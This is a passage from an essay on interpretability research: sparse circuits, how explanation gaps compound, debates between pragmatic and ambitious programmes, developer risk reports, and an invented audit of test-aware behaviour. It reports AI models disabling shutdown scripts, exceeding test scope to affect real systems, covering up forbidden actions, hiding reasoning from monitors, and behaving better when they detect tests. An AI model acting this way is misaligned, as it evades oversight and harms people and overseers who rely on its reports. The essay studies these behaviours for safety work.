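One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron or a single channel that carries one number. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the current position, where that second signal determines the answer. Across the tasks, removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network running severely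 damaged performance, so the circuits did well on both kinds of test.

Another circuit helps the model close lists in Python, which requires knowing whether a list is inside another one. The circuit estimates this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, so two brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close too few brackets at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Using the circuit to predict a failure in a new situation is stronger evidence of understanding than the circuit's size.

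The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with equal loss on the training text. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the sparse models, also compares them with a well-known 2022 circuit for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and didn't attempt to explain any neurons, whereas the sparse circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons. The researcher grants that the comparison is imperfect, because the older circuit came from a model not designed to be readable, and adds that every current method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers have devised.

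For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to read, but the model predicts text less well. A bigger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of equal ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to match the best dense ones.

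The hand-made explanations also cover only three tasks, all of which looked simple, and each took the researchers about a day. Their description of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models, which gives some reason to think that readability extends beyond the chosen circuits.

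Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate each one's activations into the other's. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. This preliminary result suggests a way to study one important behaviour, such as deception, without making a sparse copy of everything a model does.

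### Splitting up the weights

Researchers might avoid training a new network if they could break an existing one's weights into simpler pieces. Gao and colleagues mention two methods, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition. Both rewrite the weights as a sum of simple components, with the aim that only a few matter on any one input.

Take a layer with two inputs, x and y, whose outputs are 3x + y and x + 3y. All four weights affect the result, but the layer is the sum of two simpler ones:

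| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 2x + 2y | 2x + 2y |
| Component 2 | x − y | y − x |
| Whole layer | 3x + y | x + 3y |

If x and y are both 1, component 2 gives zero and component 1 alone produces the correct outputs, 4 and 4. If x is 1 and y is −1, component 1 gives zero and component 2 produces the correct outputs, 2 and −2. So if the inputs are always equal or opposite, each component handles one of the two cases, even though every individual weight is used in both.

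Such a component is part of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's feature describes the activations a computation produces. Researchers still have to label the components and test those labels by intervening, as they do with features.

### How gaps compound

Small gaps in an explanation can add up. Suppose a behaviour takes five steps in sequence, and for each step researchers can predict the output from the input on 90% of prompts. If the failures are independent, they can predict all five steps on only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of prompts.

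Something similar happens in attribution graphs. Besides the completeness score, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score, which counts only influence that they can trace all the way back to the prompt. They compared cross-layer transcoders with simpler ones that handle each layer separately, using an 18-layer model. If each step loses the same share of the influence, the replacement score should be roughly the completeness score raised to the power of the average path length:

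| Transcoder | Completeness | Average path length | Completeness to that power | Actual replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

This is a rough calculation from averages, but it fits well. The cross-layer version scores better almost entirely because its paths are shorter, partly because it merges steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", it collapsed a chain of seven Copenhagen features that appeared in the simpler version. The model may actually perform some of the merged steps, in which case the higher-scoring version omits part of the mechanism.

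The 59% in the five-step example assumes that the gaps are independent. If the explanation fails on the same prompts at every step, researchers can follow all five steps on 90% of prompts. If each step fails on a different tenth of prompts, they can follow all five on only 50%. The scrambled request for malware suggests that gaps tend to cluster on unusual prompts. Clustering raises the overall percentage but leaves some prompts with almost no explanation.

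If a model has two independent five-step routes to an answer, researchers can follow at least one of them on 1 − 0.41² ≈ 83% of prompts. But if both routes contribute to the answer, following one explains only part of it.

When the gaps in an explanation are errors of size rather than outright failures, their effect depends on the next step. A step that only checks whether a signal exceeds a threshold may remove a 10% error completely, while a step that squares the signal roughly doubles it. Researchers therefore can't judge a long explanation by the quality of its steps alone. They also need to test it end to end, by changing something at the first step and predicting the final answer.

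## Choosing a target for interpretability and judging whether it is met

Nobody has a complete account of how a large language model works, so interpretability researchers must choose which incomplete account to aim for. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks but have since moved to more attainable goals. Other researchers still defend the original hope, and some critics think it was always a mistake.

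### Working backwards from a task

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They propose that researchers start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested, and then find a "proxy task", a measurable version of that goal that researchers can attempt on today's models. They recommend trying simple methods first, including reading what the model writes, and developing new ones only if those fail.

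The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reproduced activations using few features. The errors shrank, but nobody could say how small they had to be or what a smaller error would make possible. The team learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks such as detecting harmful intent, where plain probes did better.

One of its investigations needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems when a message warned that it would be shut down before it finished. In some runs it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it complied every time. This causal summary is limited, because the research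 group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

Nanda and colleagues think a network has some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. This is a bit like the omnigenic model's distinction between core and peripheral genes. Nanda and colleagues are willing to leave the tail unexplained, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain a common behaviour but risky if it is to rule out a rare one.

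A commenter on the post objected that the most important discoveries rarely start from a plan for using them, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues grant that some researchers should work this way, but think too many already do because they enjoy it. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* raises a harder objection. Its author can imagine ambitious interpretability producing guarantees, such as a guarantee that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs, but sees no equivalent for pragmatic interpretability. The best answer is that nobody knows how to produce such a guarantee by any method. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

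### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to the DeepMind post four days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values on each run. Each run yields a small clue, and the clues can add up to a misleading picture. A proper debugger lets the programmer inspect everything, and often exposes several wrong assumptions at once.

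He also argues that advanced AI will probably differ a lot from today's models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. Turkheimer's demand for mechanism in genetics has a similar justification.

Gao admits that "full understanding" has no watertight definition, but says researchers can still measure progress. For example, they can test written explanations of activations by using them to simulate those activations, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons. He hopes this will lead to a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and then of its successors.

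One commenter thinks the goal is unattainable because an AI absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Even if a person only needs to be able to answer any one question, given enough time, they can't be certain of the answer without showing that nothing elsewhere in the network could overturn it. If they settle for good evidence instead, their project starts to look pragmatic. The objection seems right about guarantees, but it doesn't refute Gao's two arguments, because even an incomplete debugger is useful.

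Another commenter gives a better reason to want depth. Suppose developers build an alarm for deception and then train a model until it stops setting off the alarm. The training rewards honesty, but it also rewards deception that the alarm can't detect. Developers who knew what caused the deception might be able to remove the cause.

### Studying networks from the top down

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the ambitious programme misjudges what kind of thing a neural network is. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they class networks as complex systems, in which countless parts interact weakly. The weather is another such system, and meteorologists study it through pressure and fronts rather than by tracing molecules.

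They also note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can easily hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a description that short were enough, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they expect a short description to leave out unusual cases, and they add that the dangers often lie in those cases.

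Hendrycks and Hiscott base their last argument on the field's record. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. In a 2020 paper, researchers found that the highlights barely changed when they set some of the classifier's layers to random values. DeepMind later spent months finding the parts of its Chinchilla model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them.

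The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports them. Nanda and colleagues report that no method tried, including sparse autoencoders, suppressed the model's recognition of tests better than a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

The argument from size is less convincing. It rules out explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but researchers can explain one behaviour at a time, as they did with the small circuit for closing quotation marks. It also counts against top-down summaries, because a single direction for honesty contains much less information than a terabyte and will miss unusual cases too. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the broader pessimism by noting that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still working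 to explain.

Potts says that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely first on a huge amount of adversarial testing of its behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's team now works on a timescale closer to DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

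One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that investigators need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so it is important to predict what a given kind of training will do.

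These reasons could equally support deeper research. If models reason silently, understanding how one thought leads to another will matter more, and Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations reveal little about that. The best defence of the new priorities is that an investigator needs some answer soon, and a partial one may be enough. But if most large teams plan 18 months ahead, few people will be working on anything that takes ten years. Nanda and colleagues themselves describe reverse-engineering as one bet among several and don't want everyone to abandon it.

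### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay by a blogger called Yogesh, argues that the pragmatic programme combines two incompatible aims. Researchers can judge a method by whether it teaches them something about a model, or by whether it improves a score. Yogesh expects them to favour the score because it is easier to report. Work on a model's internals is also slow and takes a lot of resources, yet it has to compete with simpler methods that ignore the internals. Yogesh therefore expects only the projects that beat those methods to survive, whether or not anyone learns anything from them.

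The essay argues that its example, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't explain the mechanism because nobody can trace a sentence of its output to a particular part of the activation. It also considers the tool a risky safety monitor because it makes things up. This verdict is too harsh, since the tool helped auditors find a hidden motive they rarely found without it. But the general worry is sound, because Smith and colleagues' probe for harmful intent explained almost nothing despite a nearly perfect score.

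Nanda and colleagues reply that a task can itself test understanding. One such task is an auditing game in which the model has a secret goal. In another, researchers who think they know why a model deceives must find a minimal change to the prompt that stops it. These tasks are much better than a detection score, because guesswork and accidental correlations are less likely to succeed. But in the first version of the secret-goal game, players could win with a clever text search, because a small part of the data available to them consisted of obviously suspicious training documents.

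The two camps therefore disagree more about how long to wait for a complete explanation than about how to judge one. Both would reject an explanation that had not survived any test.

### What carries over from genetics

Some lessons from genetics apply directly to interpretability. A good predictor may contain no causes and may fail in a new population. Understanding a tiny part of a mechanism can be enough to develop a drug.

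Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over geneticists because they can change one part of a network and measure the effect. If geneticists had the same access to people, they could grow a thousand copies of Ana from the same embryo, change one letter of DNA in half of them, measure the difference in height, and repeat the experiment for every other letter. Much of the dispute about polygenic scores exists because geneticists can't run these experiments. Researchers who study a network can answer the corresponding question in an afternoon, so they have less excuse for stopping at a correlation.

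Interpretability researchers also have serious disadvantages compared with geneticists. Genetic effects on height are nearly additive, so geneticists can learn a lot by measuring variants one at a time. The parts of a network interact more strongly, and testing every combination of them quickly becomes impossible. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

Networks also change much faster than genomes. A variant that affects height today will still affect it in 20 years, unless people's circumstances change greatly. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered Mythos 5, and by December Lindsey was describing the unusual silent reasoning of Mythos 5.2. An explanation of one version is only a hypothesis about the next, so researchers have to repeat at least the most important tests after retraining.

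Finally, a model can detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, whereas a gene's effect on height doesn't change when it is studied. A model's developers may therefore collect thousands of consistent results that don't represent its behaviour in use. Careful statistics can't correct this, because the error affects every result in the same direction.

### Matching the target to the use

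Companies need different things from interpretability depending on whether they want a forecast or a guarantee. The table lists five common uses and the least demanding goal that could serve each.

| Use | Goal that suffices | Evidence of success | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting ordinary behaviour | Prediction | Forecasts for new prompts beat those of someone who sees only inputs and outputs | Accuracy drops on unfamiliar prompts or after retraining |
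| Finding the cause of an incident | Causal summary | Removing the suspected cause stops the behaviour in reruns, and removing other things doesn't | The behaviour continues, or recurs where the supposed cause is absent |
| Repairing a fault | Causal summary that holds in new conditions | The fault becomes rarer in tests that played no part in the repair, and other abilities survive | The fault returns in another setting or form |
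| Detecting hidden reasoning | Prediction for an alarm; a partial mechanism to show that the reasoning affected the answer | The method finds unspoken steps that researchers already know about, with few false alarms, and altering a step changes the answer | It misses known cases, or reacts to words in the prompt |
| Ruling out a dangerous tendency | None of the three alone | Several methods with different weaknesses find nothing, after finding most of the problems that researchers planted | Often not at all until the harm occurs |

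The incidents that Lindsey mentions show what the second row requires. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could attack a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In separate tests by another evaluator, Claude models gained access to real systems because the environment was misconfigured.

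Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Poor operational security lies outside the models, so no study of their internals would have found it. The other two causes describe the behaviour more than they explain it. A causal summary would identify something whose removal would have stopped the models. In the misconfigured tests, for instance, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Investigators could rerun those tests, tell the models in the instructions that the network is real, and see whether they hold back.

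Researchers would need enough reruns to tell whether a change had stopped the misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, there is about a 31% chance that five reruns will all be free of misbehaviour even if the change made no difference. Thirteen reruns bring that chance below 5%. The reruns also have to take place in a safe copy of the environment, which the model might recognise as a copy.

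Researchers can sometimes repair a fault in a model without knowing the mechanism behind it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. They then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over to all three, which is good evidence of a stable causal relation between the training and the fault. The results are weaker evidence about deception in settings unlike any of the tests, where Lindsey's warning about poor generalisation still applies.

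A good first check for hidden reasoning is a question with an unspoken step that researchers already know, such as Texas in the question about Dallas. Anthropic's tool for this, the J-lens, translates activations in a network's middle layers into words by averaging, over many tokens, how small changes in the activations affect later parts of the network. An improved version, the J++ lens, gives less weight to groups of activations that produce poor readings, and it finds the intermediate steps more reliably. A developer could use either tool to flag a possible hidden step, but to claim that the step affected an answer, the developer would also have to change the step and see the answer change.

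### Why ruling something out is hardest

One convincing example is enough to show that a model has a dangerous tendency, but to show that it has none, researchers have to make claims about every part of the model they haven't explained and every situation they haven't tried.

Height shows when a partial explanation can bound the effect of the causes it leaves out. The SNPs that individually passed the threshold explain about 40% of the variance, so the standard deviation of what remains is √0.6 × 65 ≈ 50 millimetres. The prediction for a man or woman will usually be within about 10 centimetres of their actual height, even though most of the variance is unexplained. This works because the remaining causes mostly have small effects that are roughly additive.

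The limit doesn't hold for a rare cause with a large effect. Achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, usually results from one change to a single gene. It affects roughly one person in 25,000 and makes adults about 45 centimetres shorter, so it adds about 450²/25,000 ≈ 8 square millimetres to a variance of 4,225 square millimetres, or 0.2%. A score could account for 99.8% of the variance in height and still miss the main reason a person with achondroplasia is short. A model that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger poses the same problem, so its developers can't assume that the unexplained part of the network consists of small effects that add up.

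The same problem affects searches of past behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

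This is reassuring, but four rediscovered cases are a weak test of the search. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, so other kinds of incidents might be harder to spot. Even a perfect search would only show what the models had done so far.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, the way the company trained these models, and tests of the finished models. Each argument alone supports a weaker conclusion, "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

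Weak arguments can combine into a strong one if they are independent. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous tendency, then get three reassuring results, each three times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the results are independent, the chance falls to about 1%. If a dangerous model that passes one test would pass the others for the same reason, the three results count as one and the chance falls only to about 8%. For example, a dangerous model could pass all three by recognising that they are tests. Anthropic lists such recognition among the report's limitations and says it may be more common than the company believes.

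The company claims less about severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It argues that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is very unlikely. This is sensible because tests can easily miss the relevant context.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made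 them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says the company removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change. The distinction between a low risk and an aligned model would matter even if the reviewers were wrong about some details. An argument based on limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable, and at some point the developer will need evidence about what the model tends to do.

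Interpretability can add to that evidence only to the extent that it can find problems. In the auditing game with a planted motive, auditors using natural language autoencoders succeeded at most 15% of the time. Suppose a real model has a 10% chance of a similar hidden motive and one such audit finds nothing. The chance falls only to 0.085/0.985 ≈ 8.6%. If audits found 95% of planted motives, it would fall to about 0.6%. Researchers who report that an audit found nothing should therefore always report how often the same method finds problems known to be there.

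### An audit from start to finish

In an invented example, a company asks an auditor to review a new model before release. In the company's safety test, the model works as an office assistant, makes a mistake and has a chance to delete the record of it. It deletes the record in 5 of 500 runs, or 1%. The company wants to cite this figure as an estimate of how often the model will do the same in ordinary use. The auditor suspects that the model behaves well in the test because it believes it is being tested.

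The auditor starts with behaviour, as Potts would. She rewrites the scenario with realistic names, a longer history of emails and a few typing errors, and the model deletes the record in 35 of 500 runs, or 7%. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, but the rewrite changed many things at once. For example, the realistic emails might make the mistake seem more embarrassing and give the model more reason to hide it. So she gathers three kinds of evidence from the model's internals.

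She trains a probe to distinguish prompts that announce a test from prompts that describe real use. On new office tasks its AUROC is 0.95, and the model deletes records less often when the probe's reading is high. On coding tasks the AUROC is only 0.75.

Next she makes a steering vector from the same kinds of prompt. Nanda and colleagues report that several vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, so the choice of vector matters. She picks the vector that best stops the model from mentioning tests, and only then counts deletions. If she tried 20 and kept the one that caused the most deletions, she would exaggerate the effect. Subtracting her chosen vector raises deletions in the company's scenario from 1% to 6%, while random vectors of the same size leave them at 1%. In the realistic scenario, subtracting it leaves deletions at 7%. If the vector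 contained something that supports good behaviour in general, deletions should have risen there too.

Last, she traces a partial circuit. Features that respond to placeholder names such as "Company X" activate features for fictional scenarios, which activate features for leaving the record alone. Suppressing the fictional-scenario features makes deletions more common. This account holds for 60% of the prompts she examines.

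She then applies the five tests:

| Test | Probe | Steering result | Partial circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it predict new cases? | Yes, for office tasks | Not on its own, since it describes what happens after a change | On about 60% of prompts |
| Does it predict the results of interventions? | Not tested | Yes, in this scenario | Yes, for the features she suppressed |
| Does it hold in new conditions? | Much less well on coding tasks | Not yet known | Not yet known |
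| Does it name the parts and steps? | No | No | Some of them |
| Does it fit in a human head? | The label does, but it might be wrong | Yes | Yes |

The probe shows that the model's activations contain information that distinguishes test prompts from realistic ones, and that this information helps predict deletions on office tasks. It doesn't show that the model uses the information.

The steering result justifies the claim that, in this scenario, removing one particular direction makes the model delete records about six times as often. The removal probably has this effect by eliminating something that the test prompts have and the realistic ones lack, but that might not be a belief about being tested. Nanda and colleagues ask whether the direction in Sonnet 4.5 really represented fiction. The auditor can investigate by adding convincing evidence that the artificial scenario is real, and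 that the realistic one is a test. If the deletion rate depends on this evidence and not on the style of the prompt, "belief" becomes a reasonable description.

We can conclude from the circuit that placeholder names are one cause of the model leaving the record alone, but not that they are the only cause, because 40% of the prompts remain unexplained. If the company replaces the names, the model may still recognise the test in some other way.

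The auditor tells the company not to cite the 1%, because the model's good behaviour depends on features of the test that ordinary use may lack. She could have decided this from the behaviour and the steering result, without the circuit. But the circuit helps her design a better test by suggesting which details to change first. She can also use it to predict that deletions should become more common with real-looking names and no steering, and then check whether they do. She doesn't present 7% as the maximum either, because it comes from one scenario.

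If steering had left deletions at 1%, she could not have approved the figure on that basis. The vector might not have captured how the model recognises this test, or other parts of the network might have compensated. In either case, she would advise the company to release the model without giving it permission to delete records, because that precaution works whether or not the model treats a situation as a test.
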